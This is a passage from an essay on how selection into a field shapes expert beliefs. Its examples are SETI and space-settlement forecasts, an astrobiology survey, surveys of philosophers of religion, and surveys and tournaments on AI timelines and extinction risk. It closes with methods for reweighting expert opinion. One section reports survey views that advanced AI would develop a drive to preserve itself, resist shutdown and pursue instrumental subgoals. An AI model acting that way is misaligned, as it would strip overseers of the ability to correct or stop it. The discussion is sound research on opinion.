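Shostak's prediction was also conditional. *Intelligent life up there?* (Kanellos, 2004) reports his forecast that astronomers will detect signals by 2025 "assuming that they are out there". H. Paul Shuch, a SETI colleague, objects in *When Will We Achieve Contact?* that this condition is the whole difficulty. He accepts that one can project the growth of human technology from past trends, but thinks Shostak "should know better" than to predict something that depends on events beyond human control.

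Shostak backed his forecast at a 2003 lecture in Bremen by promising everyone in the audience a cup of Starbucks coffee if nobody had found a signal by 2027, according to Scientific American's *Intelligent Aliens May Know about Us Well before We Find Out*. He has repeated the offer many times since.

| Year | Forecast of a detection | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Within two dozen years | 2027 |
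| 2004 | Within about two decades | About 2025 |
| 2006 | Within two dozen years | 2030 |
| 2012 | Within 24 years | 2036 |
| 2014 | Within two dozen years, if funding continues | 2038 |
| 2017 | Within 20 years | 2037 |
| 2020 | By 2036 | 2036 |

Until 2012, Seth Shostak's forecast date for detecting an alien signal moved later as fast as time passed. He told an Ohio audience that it would take another two dozen years, according to Centauri Dreams' *A Hunt for ET in Binary Systems?* (2006), and he gave the same forecast in a 2012 talk, *ET is (probably) out there*. Since then he has stayed close to 2036. In 2020 he still reasoned that search speed follows computer speed, as quoted in The Debrief's *SETI Astronomer Bets You a Cup of Coffee that We Find Aliens*. That year he also told an online audience that he was "still betting on a signal by 2036", according to *Scientists reckon they know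 when we'll finally hear from aliens* (Vij, 2024). RNZ's *Scientists sense they are getting closer to discovering aliens* (2021) reports that he remained convinced in June 2021.

The 2004 forecast has therefore failed. The coffee promised to the Bremen audience is due in 2027, and Shostak has given himself about another decade. He attributes part of the delay to the incomplete Allen Telescope Array, on which he had based his projection. The array was meant to have 350 dishes but had only 42 in 2014, according to Hot Air's *I think we'll find E.T. within two dozen years* (2014), and a budget shortfall shut it down for most of 2011. As in fusion, the funding shortage was real, but a full array might also have found nothing.

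In 2017 Shostak told science journalists that a search would need to cover at least a million star systems to have a reasonable chance of success. If Drake's guess of one civilisation for every 10 million stars is right, a perfect search of a million would have only about a 10% chance of finding anything. The chance would be about 63% if civilisations were ten times as common.

Finding no signal so far is weak evidence against either man's estimate. Suppose astronomers had searched 1% of the stars and frequencies where a signal could be. Even if there were one signal, they would have a 99% chance of finding nothing, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99 and estimates should barely change. People who join SETI as optimists can therefore remain optimists for a whole career without ignoring any evidence.

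Their optimism takes different forms. As a young man, Drake half expected to find the galaxy full of radio chatter. By 2011 he no longer did, but he was still sure that success was only a matter of time, according to Scientific American. In Specktor's *'I have no doubt that life is out there'*, the astrophysicist Emma Chapman takes the same view but gives no date. Shostak has named dates for over twenty years, yet when an interviewer asked him whether we are alone in the universe, he answered "It's possible", according to Mahaffey's *Out There*.

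### Asking scientists outside the field

SETI researchers are too few to poll usefully, but they belong to the wider field of astrobiology, which studies how life begins and where else it might exist. Critics have long suspected that people who expect to find extraterrestrial life are more likely to enter the field. Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues tested this in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life* (*Nature Astronomy*, 2025) by putting the same statement to astrobiologists and to scientists in other fields.

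In February and March 2024, they emailed both groups to ask how strongly members agreed that at least basic life is likely to exist beyond Earth.

| | Astrobiologists | Other scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 1,176 | 1,397 |
| Answered | 521 (44%) | 534 (38%) |
| Agreed or strongly agreed | 86.6% | 88.4% |
| Strongly disagreed | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The outsiders agreed slightly more often, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Physicists and biologists also gave similar answers, although people often say that physicists are more hopeful about alien life. Vickers and colleagues conclude that the agreement figures are consistent with no selection effect.

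If scientists who agreed with the statement were twice as likely as the rest to become astrobiologists, the 88.4% agreement among scientists outside the field would imply about 94% agreement among astrobiologists. The actual figure was 86.6%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Selection this strong could have gone undetected only if something else had offset it, for example if studying the origin of life made astrobiologists more doubtful that life begins easily.

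The two groups differ in their share of strong skeptics. Based on the percentages, about 13 of the other scientists strongly disagreed, compared with only about 2 of the astrobiologists. Astrobiology is missing some strong skeptics, but they are so rare among scientists that their absence barely changes the field's average. Selection has little effect on a belief that nearly all potential recruits share.

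The comparison can't show the effect of anything the two groups share. Both consist of scientists, who may all have absorbed the same argument about the enormous number of planets, and neither has seen direct evidence of alien life. Fewer than half of either group replied, and scientists who find the subject silly were perhaps the least likely to do so. Agreement also doesn't measure confidence, since someone who puts the probability at 55% and someone who puts it at 99.9% can both agree that life elsewhere is "likely". Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is thin and claim only moderate confidence. When a reviewer objected that the evidence was effectively zero, they asked four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology to rate it, and after about 20 minutes the four agreed on 7 out of 10. People at an astrobiology centre are probably not neutral judges of that question.

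They also chose their astrobiologists broadly. The sample included many chemists who study the origin of life on Earth and whose careers don't depend on finding it elsewhere. SETI is a much narrower specialty, and its members need to believe much more. Among the astrobiologists, 67.4% agreed that extraterrestrial organisms larger and more complex than bacteria were likely to exist, and 58.2% agreed about intelligence like ours or greater. The team didn't ask the outsiders about either statement. Even the statement about intelligence covers the whole universe, while a radio astronomer can detect a civilisation only if it is close enough and sends signals at the right time.

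Believing that alien life exists hasn't made astrobiologists quick to accept claims that someone has found it. When the same team later asked them whether scientists had probably found life on the planet K2-18b, most said no, according to *Does a distant alien world harbor promising signs of life?*. IBTimes UK's *Did NASA Find Alien Life?* reports that 40.3% were neutral on a similar claim about ancient life in a Martian rock.

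### Gerard O'Neill and the L5 Society

Gerard O'Neill, a particle physicist at Princeton, applied to become an astronaut in the 1960s, and NASA turned him down. In 1969 he asked his first-year students whether a planet's surface was the best place for a growing industrial civilisation. They decided that it wasn't, and he spent the next few years designing large rotating cylinders in space whose spin would imitate gravity. Settlers would build them mostly from lunar material, because lifting material from the Moon takes far less energy than lifting it from Earth.

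O'Neill published a table in the September 1974 issue of *Physics Today* with the earliest dates he thought possible for four sizes of space colony. The first, for 10,000 people, could be ready in 1988, and the largest, for up to 20 million, in 2008. He expected the first to cost about as much as the Apollo programme. The plan depended on cheap launches by the Space Shuttle, which NASA then expected to fly dozens of times a year, but it never flew more than nine times in a year. In 2026 about ten people live in orbit at a time, all of them on government space stations.

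Carolyn and Keith Henson founded the L5 Society in 1975 to promote his plan. They named it after L5, one of the points where the gravity of Earth and the Moon would hold a colony in a steady position. Its stated aim was to disband at a mass meeting there, and one of its slogans was "L5 in '95". K. Eric Drexler, who later proposed the assembler, was an active member. People who thought colonies were a century away had little reason to join a club whose members hoped to emigrate, so members were likely to expect colonies soon. The society had about 10,000 members at its peak and helped stop the United States from joining a treaty that would have restricted mining on the Moon. In 1987 it merged into what is now the National Space Society.

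Senator William Proxmire, who ridiculed the government's SETI work in 1978, had already promised "not a penny" for O'Neill's colonies. O'Neill could fairly have blamed the missed dates on money, since nobody funded the programme he described. But his forecast required a government to spend as much as it did on Apollo, so it was partly a forecast about politics, and a physicist who wants to live in space has no special insight into politics.

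### Elon Musk's dates for Mars

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with the long-term aim of settling Mars. Earth and Mars line up for an efficient journey only about every 26 months, so missing a launch window delays a mission by at least two years.

| Year | Target announced by Musk or SpaceX | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A person on Mars in 10 years at best, 15 to 20 at worst | The best case failed, and the worst case runs to 2031 |
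| 2016 | An uncrewed capsule on Mars as soon as 2018 | SpaceX dropped the plan in 2017 |
| 2017 | Two cargo ships on Mars in 2022, and people in 2024 | Neither flew |
| 2020 | People on Mars in about six years, or four with luck | Missed |
| 2024 | Uncrewed Starships leaving in 2026, and people in 2028 | SpaceX put the Moon first |

In February 2026, Musk said SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, while one on Mars would take more than twenty.

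Musk's dates may not have been sincere forecasts. He labelled the 2022 target "aspirational" on the slide that announced it, and an early date helps to recruit engineers and excite investors. Unlike his planned Mars missions, his rockets have eventually flown. In 2011 SpaceX promised that its Falcon Heavy would fly in 2013, and it flew in 2018. Many in the industry doubted that reusing boosters would pay, but SpaceX now reuses them routinely. People who rightly discounted Musk's dates were often wrong when they discounted the technology too.

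### Possible and near

Selection can act on one of these beliefs and have little effect on the other. Suppose 700 of 1,000 engineers think people could one day settle space, and 100 of those 700 expect it within 30 years. Ten of those 100 take jobs in the field because they hope to see it happen. Only 1% of the other 900 do, whether they think settlement is distant or impossible.

| Belief | All engineers | In the field |
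|---|---|---|
| Settlement is possible and near | 100 (10%) | 10 (53%) |
| Settlement is possible but distant | 600 (60%) | 6 (32%) |
| Settlement is impossible | 300 (30%) | 3 (16%) |

The share who think settlement is possible rises only from 70% to 84% between the two groups, while the share who think it is near rises from 10% to 53%. A pollster who asked both groups only whether settlement was possible might conclude that selection hardly mattered. The *Nature Astronomy* survey similarly asked whether life exists, not when anyone will find it, so its reassuring result is weak evidence about forecasts like Shostak's.

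### The Weinersmiths' change of mind

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, set out to write a guide to the coming settlement of space. Several years of research changed their minds, and *A City on Mars* (2023) argues that settlement is much harder and further off than its supporters claim. They don't rule it out, but they recommend doing decades of research first and then sending many people at once.

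The Weinersmiths think readers have been misled partly because advocates write most of the popular books on space settlement. Those books dwell on rockets, which are the advocates' strength. The Weinersmiths worry more about biology and law. Nobody has conceived or borne a child in space, and nobody knows whether a pregnancy or a childhood in Martian gravity, 38% of Earth's, would go well. Nobody has run a sealed habitat that reliably feeds its inhabitants for years. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, and a rush for the best sites could start a conflict. Obstetricians and lawyers could have raised these problems earlier, but they had little reason to write books about Mars.

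They began as enthusiasts, so their conclusion can't be the result of doubters choosing to study the subject. That doesn't settle how much weight such changes of mind deserve. They also had some reason to prefer a surprising answer, because another optimistic book about cities on Mars would have attracted less attention.

Robert Zubrin, an aerospace engineer who founded the Mars Society in 1998, had answered many of the standard objections in *The Case for Mars* (1996). He argued that people could reach Mars within ten years for a small part of NASA's budget, if the government chose to go. Crews would make their return fuel from the Martian atmosphere. He estimated that radiation on a round trip would add about one percentage point to an astronaut's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, which he considered acceptable for volunteers. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover has since made oxygen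 from Martian air, which supports part of his plan, although it made only 122 grams in two years.

Zubrin's case is strongest for visiting Mars, and the Weinersmiths mostly object to settling it. A crew's willingness to accept a cancer risk on a two-and-a-half-year mission doesn't show that children can grow up there. Zubrin can reply that people will learn how to live on Mars only by going, as earlier settlers learned in other harsh places. The Weinersmiths would rather start by breeding animals in orbit and testing sealed habitats on Earth. Those experiments would cost far less than a Mars mission, and advocates who are confident of the results have as much reason as skeptics to want them done.

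## Separating selection from learning and socialization

It is hard to find out why experts believe what they do, because nobody assigns careers at random, and a survey taken at a single time measures only the combined result of selection, learning and socialization.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose the members of a field put the risk of some disaster at 30% on average, and people outside it put the risk at 10%. Records from before the members joined show that they already averaged 22%, so selection accounts for 12 points of the 20-point gap. The other 8 points arose after they joined. To separate learning from socialization, researchers recruit outsiders who also began at 22% and have them study the same evidence without joining. If these outsiders end at 27%, learning accounts for 5 of the 8 points, and socialization probably accounts for the other 3.

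A training programme with more good applicants than places could separate selection from its own effects by drawing lots among applicants close to the cut-off. This would not require any records from before entry. Because chance decided who got in, any later difference between the winners and the losers would be an effect of the programme. The lottery would not separate learning from socialization unless the programme also randomly assigned people to mentors with different views.

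| Evidence | What it can show | What exists for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs recorded before entry | How large selection is | Forecasts by a few prominent people, such as Shane Legg's from before he co-founded DeepMind, and one-off surveys of students |
| The same people followed over time | Whether a field's average moves because members change their minds or because new people join | 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019, and the LEAP panel since 2025 |
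| Near-random admission | How much the field itself changes people | No known study |
| Equally informed outsiders | Whether evidence alone produces the insiders' views | The skeptics in the 2023 project on AI risk, who worked on it for a median of 80 hours |

The 2023 skeptics hardly changed their estimates after those 80 hours, which suggests that the evidence alone does not produce the concerned experts' views. But the organisers had picked them because they disagreed with those experts, so they don't represent informed outsiders in general. A study of near-random admission would cost less. MATS, which turns away most of its applicants, could ask those just above and below its cut-off for their extinction risk estimates, then ask them again two years later.

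### Philosophy of religion

Philosophers of religion study the arguments for and against the existence of God, and many had a view on the question long before they read any philosophy. Several surveys have compared them with other philosophers, which makes their field the best-measured parallel to AI.

In a 2009 poll of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 72.3% of the specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 11.6% of the other philosophers. The 72.3% comes from only 47 specialists. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, gives both percentages alongside two earlier surveys of her own. Kraay (2013), in *Method and Madness in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy of Religion*, counts a larger group of philosophers with doctorates. The last column of the table shows how many times as likely as other philosophers theists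 would have to be to choose the specialty if selection explained the whole gap.

| Survey | Specialists | Theists among specialists | Theists among other philosophers | Preference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bourget and Chalmers | 47 | 72.3% | 11.6% | 20 times |
| The larger group, from Kraay's counts | 101 | 69.3% | 13.2% | 15 times |
| De Cruz, 2011–12 | 271 | 73.1% | 23.9% | 9 times |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 119 | 60.5% | 15% | 9 times |

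The gap is large in every survey, though Kraay notes that neither of the two he examined defined "theism", so respondents may have understood it in different ways. Believers were ten times as likely as doubters to join the hypothetical field of 20 believers and 8 doubters, and a preference of that size is realistic for at least one academic subject.

The gap could also come from learning, if the arguments for God are good and the specialists know them best. De Cruz asked philosophers of religion why they had chosen the subject and how their beliefs had changed. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs and analysed 139 replies, 61.1% of them from theists. Respondents could give more than one reason for specialising, and 43.9% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, while 33.1% mentioned an interest in the philosophical questions. De Cruz suspects that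 these answers understate the influence of religion, because philosophers like to think that arguments guide them.

Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, often as undergraduates who had just met the standard objections, and 13 had gone the other way. Reversing all 30 changes would give the sample 89 theists instead of 85, assuming all 17 had been theists. So these changes don't explain why the specialists are more religious than other philosophers. Most of the gap must already have existed when they chose the subject, or have opened because other philosophers lost their faith.

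De Cruz also found that 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics in her sample were former believers, while only 11 of the 85 theists were former unbelievers. She attributes this to selection, since people with no religious background are less likely to find the subject interesting and so would be less likely to enter the field. Leaving aside people with more complicated histories, about 32 of the same respondents began as unbelievers, of whom 11 (34%) became theists, and about 86 began as believers, of whom 12 (14%) stopped believing. Unbelievers in the sample were therefore more than twice as likely to convert as believers were to lose their faith. Perhaps the arguments for God are persuasive, or perhaps specialists who lose their faith tend to leave the field and so are not surveyed.

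The case for selection has another gap, because De Cruz did not ask philosophers in other specialties how their beliefs had changed. Suppose 40% of philosophy students begin as theists and most of them lose their faith, except in philosophy of religion, where believing colleagues help them keep it. Socialization would then explain part of the difference even though few philosophers of religion changed their minds. About 30% of De Cruz's respondents worked at faith-based institutions, where they would have had such colleagues.

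Belief also affects how philosophers judge arguments. De Cruz cites experiments in which theists rated arguments for God more highly and atheists rated arguments against God more highly. Paul Draper and Ryan Nichols have argued that this kind of bias is widespread in the field, but Kraay finds their evidence from its published work unpersuasive. Only 18% of De Cruz's respondents reported little or no change in their beliefs. Most commonly, the others had become less dogmatic, had found better grounds for what they already thought, or had a history too complicated to classify. De Cruz takes this as a sign that prejudice is a smaller problem than critics suppose. But finding better arguments for a belief doesn't show that someone would have noticed if it were false.

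De Cruz doesn't think philosophers should doubt their views merely because their upbringing led them to the subject. She is more worried about ideas that nobody examines. Christian doctrines such as the Trinity have a large philosophical literature, while Jain or Mormon doctrines have almost none, because few Jains or Mormons enter the field. The case against AI risk has a similar problem if the people who could make it best have gone into other work.

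The parallel with AI is limited because most people have encountered religion by the age of ten, whereas few students arrive at university with a settled view of AGI. Selection on prior belief is therefore probably weaker in AI, except in specialties such as AI safety that recruit people through their concerns about AI.

### Knowledge of AI risk and worry about it

For his 2025 survey, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 answered. Their views formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of all respondents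 thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also found that only 21% of respondents knew at least a fair amount about *instrumental convergence*, the idea from AI safety that capable systems will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. *Scalable oversight* means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew about it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, which would make it a matter of learning.

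However, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. The association could also run in the other direction, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's list of concepts included *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone who recognises that phrase has probably spent time on the forums where people discuss it, so the test partly measures which community a person belongs to. The survey included only seven or eight safety researchers, judging by the published percentages and averages, and most came from the fellowship that supported the study. They had applied to the same programme and probably read the same material, so selection, learning and socialization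 could each explain why they agreed.

Field then directly tested whether new information changes people's views. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked for their opinions before and after it. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but no reading had a statistically significant effect.

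If unfamiliarity were the main cause of skepticism, the warnings should have reduced it at least a little. But they took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per warning, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The 24 who dropped out may also have been the people the warnings annoyed most. The result is some evidence that reading a few pages won't change an expert's mind, but weaker evidence that years of study wouldn't.

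The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026 changed its views more, after a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and questions. But 61% of the 89 people whose answers they could match chose the same range of probabilities before and after. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and did no later survey to see whether the changes lasted. About 180 people attended, and 40 answered the first survey but not the second. Some of those 40 may have left because they found the argument weak.

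Kestin and Soares also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, using the exact wording of a 2023 public statement. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, and afterwards 96% did. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same sentence in 2024, and 70% of American voters in 2023. The choice to attend therefore probably explains much more of the audience's agreement than the talk does. How much more is uncertain, because AI changed a great deal between the surveys and the talk could raise agreement by at most seven points.

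Familiarity correlated with greater concern among Field's respondents, but not among people arriving at the Harvard talk. After the talk, the more familiar attendees were, if anything, less worried than the newcomers. The way each study found its participants can explain the difference. Field invited conference authors whatever they thought about risk, so his sample included people who had never considered the subject and weren't worried. Few such people went to the Harvard talk, so the newcomers there were probably unusually worried for people who knew so little. A correlation between knowledge and concern in one such sample is therefore poor evidence that knowledge causes concern.

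Undergraduates are useful to study because most have not yet chosen a career. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) invited every Harvard undergraduate to take the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* and analysed 273 replies. The 98 who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely than the other 175 to expect AI to surpass people at almost everything within 30 years, and more likely to want extinction risk treated as a global priority. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, especially the one on extinction risk.

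Taking an AI class may itself have changed students' views. Such a course mostly covers how the systems work, and students who understand them may be more impressed by their progress. But students also choose their classes, and 20% of all respondents said AI had influenced their choice. Hirabayashi and colleagues did not ask students' opinions before the class, and computer science students were over-represented among respondents. Students who had taken a class gave forecasts roughly in line with those of AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. If that similarity is real, much of the difference between AI researchers and other people is already present after a single course. That is evidence against slow socialization on the job, but selection and early learning remain equally possible.

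### The same forecasters, asked twice

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues were apparently the first to ask the same AI researchers for forecasts twice (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey. 84 replied, and 49 of them gave forecasts comparable with their earlier ones. In 2016 those 49 had given HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2062, and in 2019 they gave it an even chance by 2076.

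The sample is so small that the 14-year delay could easily be due to chance. The people who replied were also less likely to have taken their first degree in Asia (14%, against 29% of those who didn't reply), and researchers from Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that working in AI steadily makes people more hopeful about it.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of conference authors, whose averaged forecast was 2060, close to the 2058 that the same method gave for the 2016 sample. Newcomers with earlier forecasts may have offset veterans whose forecasts had moved later, but the two groups answered different questions in 2019. The veterans forecast HLMI as the 2016 survey had defined it, while the new sample forecast machines that beat the typical worker at 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is easier to achieve.

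Forecasts of particular achievements changed much more. The 2016 sample expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2059, and the 2019 sample by 2034, even though the later question was stricter. The 2016 sample gave an even chance that AI would beat people at a set of Atari games by 2033, and the 2019 sample by 2024. DeepMind announced the result in March 2020. The revision was in the right direction but too small, as we would expect from people who learn from evidence cautiously. The two samples were mostly different people, so newcomers could account for part of the change.

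In the new sample, researchers who expected these achievements early were not noticeably more likely to expect HLMI early. Their HLMI forecasts may therefore reflect something other than their knowledge of current systems, such as temperament or the opinions of people around them. Alternatively, a link may exist but not have shown up because each person forecast only three achievements.

The LEAP panel is larger and more recent. Over the nine months to spring 2026, its experts came to expect slightly more of AI by 2040, and its superforecasters' expectations rose about twice as much. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants ended within one point of their earlier forecast on its ten-point scale. Another 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, so most of the larger changes cancelled out.

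Superforecasters mostly work outside AI, so the opinions of AI colleagues can hardly explain why their forecasts moved further than the experts' did. Public evidence of AI progress is a better explanation, though a shift in the general mood could also have moved them, since they read the same news and commentary as everyone else. LEAP's data can't yet distinguish these explanations, because its participants' forecasts for 2040 won't resolve for years.

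### The change after 2022

The strongest evidence that AI researchers learn from events comes from comparing surveys of different people. After the release of ChatGPT, AI authors' HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Newcomers can't explain a shift that large. If a quarter of the 2023 respondents were new to the field and the rest still expected HLMI in 2060, the newcomers' average forecast would have to be 2008 to produce an overall average of 2047. The published dates aren't simple averages, but no realistic group of newcomers could have moved them so far.

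The wording of the questions doesn't explain the change in forecasts either. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all of the 2016 questions and got nearly the same date, even though the conferences had grown rapidly in those six years and brought in many new authors. Forecasts then changed quickly once researchers saw a system do things most of them had not expected so soon.

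Comparing surveys that asked different questions can be misleading. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift towards earlier dates, from an even chance of HLMI around mid-century in Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2061 in 2016 and 2047 in 2023, although the first step is to a later date. The respondents and the definition of HLMI both changed between those first two surveys, so that step is weak evidence about whether anyone changed their mind.

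Socialization may still have contributed to the change after 2022. Once respected researchers began to say that HLMI might be near, a doctoral student could move her forecast earlier without studying the evidence herself. But colleagues' opinions can't explain why the whole field moved at once, soon after a public demonstration. Outside the field, 85% of undergraduates in the 2024 Harvard survey said that the recent improvement in AI had surprised them too.

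This evidence concerns timelines, and researchers' views of danger have changed less clearly. In 2019 the median researcher gave a 2% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad", and in 2023 the median was 5%. The increase could reflect learning, a different mix of respondents, or the habit of answering in round numbers. ChatGPT showed researchers that machines could write fluently, but it gave them much less evidence about whether people could control a machine more capable than themselves. Until researchers have equally clear evidence about control, their prior beliefs and their colleagues' views will probably influence their extinction risk estimates more than their timelines.

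## How to correct expert opinion for selection

A reader who cannot judge the technical arguments about AI still has to decide how much to believe the experts. Their average opinion reflects both what they learned in the field and the beliefs that led them to enter it, so a reader who ignores it to avoid those beliefs also loses what the experts learned.

*The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, an essay by Emrik, explains why the problem would arise even among perfectly rational experts with the same values and starting beliefs. People come across different evidence by luck. Those whose evidence favours string theory, for example, have the most to gain from studying it further, so they become the string theorists.

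Relying on the most eminent experts doesn't help. People judge expertise by signs such as citations, confidence and how difficult the work looks, and researchers have an incentive to improve those signs as well as their work. If only half of the variation in apparent expertise reflects real differences, someone who looks far above average is probably only half as far above it as she looks.

### How far the evidence moved an expert

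One correction uses the change in an expert's belief and ignores its level. The reader asks what probability she gave the claim before she knew much about it and what she gives it now, converts both to odds, and divides the current odds by the earlier odds. The result is the likelihood ratio of everything that changed her belief, and the reader can multiply their own starting odds by it.

In the invented field of 28 AI researchers, a believer went from 60% to 75%, which doubled her odds. A reader who starts at 20% should therefore go to 33%. A doubter who went from 10% to 18% gives the same answer, so the reader can ask either kind of expert. But he has to ask individuals, because the field's average understates the change. It rose from 46% to 59%, which looks like a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 and would take him to about 30%.

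Shane Legg's published forecasts allow the same calculation for a real person. Relative to his 2011 distribution, his 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3, and his later 65% implies about 5.6. A reader who would have given 10% before seeing any of that evidence should move to 25% based on the first forecast, or 38% based on the later one.

This works only if the reader's 10% predates that evidence. Most people have used a chatbot by now, and a reader who has already raised her estimate because of it would count it twice. The method also depends on the expert's memory, since few people wrote down what they thought at 20. And it attributes the expert's whole change to evidence. If an expert entered at 22% and is now at 30%, but the last 3 points came from her colleagues' opinions, the apparent ratio is 1.5 and the ratio for the evidence alone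 is 1.3.

A commenter on Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) proposes a shortcut in which people who have seen no evidence themselves multiply their own odds by the expert's current odds. That is correct if the expert started at 50%, because her odds then equal her likelihood ratio. The shortcut gives badly wrong answers in the invented field, where a believer at 75% would move the reader from 20% to 43% and a doubter at 18% would move him down to 5%, even though both experts had seen the same evidence in favour.

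### Reweighting by belief on entry

Pollsters who interview too many graduates give each graduate's answer less weight. We can do the same for experts if we know what each believed on entry and how common those beliefs are in some wider population. We then weight each expert's current answer by the share of the population that holds the expert's entry beliefs, divided by the share of the field that held those beliefs on entry.

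Believers are 20 of the 28 people in the invented field (71%) but only 20% of all students, so each believer gets a weight of 0.28 and each doubter a weight of 2.8. The weighted average of their current beliefs is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 18%, or about 29.5%.

The 33% above is what one person who starts at 20% should conclude, while the 29.5% is the average that the whole population would reach. The average is lower because nobody in the population started at 20%, and four fifths of them started at 10%, where the same evidence moves people less. Stronger evidence widens the difference up to a point. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the person who starts at 20% goes to 71% and the population average goes to 61%. A reader who trusts her own starting belief should use the individual figure, and one who wants to know what informed people in general would think should use the population average.

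Reweighting also reduces the effective sample size. The eight doubters now carry most of the weight, so the 28 replies are about as informative as 12 unweighted ones. If those eight are unusual doubters, perhaps because they were curious enough to join the field anyway, the result misrepresents doubters in general. If the field had contained no doubters, reweighting could not have corrected for their absence.

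### The 2022 tournament's experts, reweighted

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* doesn't split the experts' estimates by attendance, so we can only calculate bounds on what their median would be if they had attended as rarely as the superforecasters.

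We treat the 3% as an average for now. The table shows the reweighted figure under different assumptions about how much more worried the attendees were.

| Assumption | Attendees' average | Other experts' average | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups gave the same estimates | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Attendees gave twice as much | 4.2% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Attendees gave five times as much | 5.6% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
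| Other experts all gave zero | 7.1% | 0% | 0.6% |

Even the absurd last row stays above the superforecasters' 0.38%, because reweighting can divide an average by at most 42 ÷ 9, or about 4.7, and the gap between the groups was about eightfold. However, the 42% covers experts on every risk in the tournament. If more than about 71% of the AI specialists had attended a meetup, reweighting could lower their average to 0.38%.

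The 3% is a median, which reweighting can move further. In the extreme cases, where the attendees gave all the highest or all the lowest estimates, the reweighted median falls at about the 32nd or the 68th percentile of the experts' original answers. It could therefore match the superforecasters' 0.38% if almost a third of the AI experts had given that figure or less. That would require a very lopsided split between attendees and other experts, so differences in attendance probably explain some of the gap but leave most of it unexplained.

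Attendance is only a proxy for what people believed when they entered the field, and weighting can't correct for people who left. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Groups selected in opposite directions

If nobody recorded what experts believed when they entered a field, a reader can look for two informed groups whose members probably joined for opposite reasons, and treat their estimates as the ends of a range. The invented field's estimate ended at 59%. The second field, which drew mostly doubters from the same 1,000 students, ended at 20% on the same evidence. The informed average of 29.5% lies between them. The midpoint of 39% is too high, so the method gives a range but not a best guess within it.

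AI safety researchers and superforecasters may be selected in opposite directions. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion of the tournament, one commenter argued that people who overestimate the danger are more likely to become AI safety experts. Another replied that superforecasters may be selected too, since a skilled forecaster who came to fear AI may have left general forecasting to work on it. Superforecasters would then include too few people worried about AI, just as AI safety includes too few skeptics.

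The width of the range depends on how the groups were chosen. The 2022 tournament gives 0.38% to 3%. The smaller 2023 project gives 0.12% to 20% for a slightly different catastrophe, but the Forecasting Research Institute recruited its two groups because they strongly disagreed. That range reflects how far the recruiters searched for disagreement more than where informed opinion lies.

Skill at forecasting doesn't remove the difference. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the tournament's superforecasters with users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site. In summer 2022 the superforecasters gave a 9% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, while Metaculus users gave 30% on a very similar question. Alexander suspects that Metaculus is popular with people who already worry about such risks.

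The truth can also lie outside a range. On the tournament's questions about AI progress that have since resolved, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress.

### People who changed their minds

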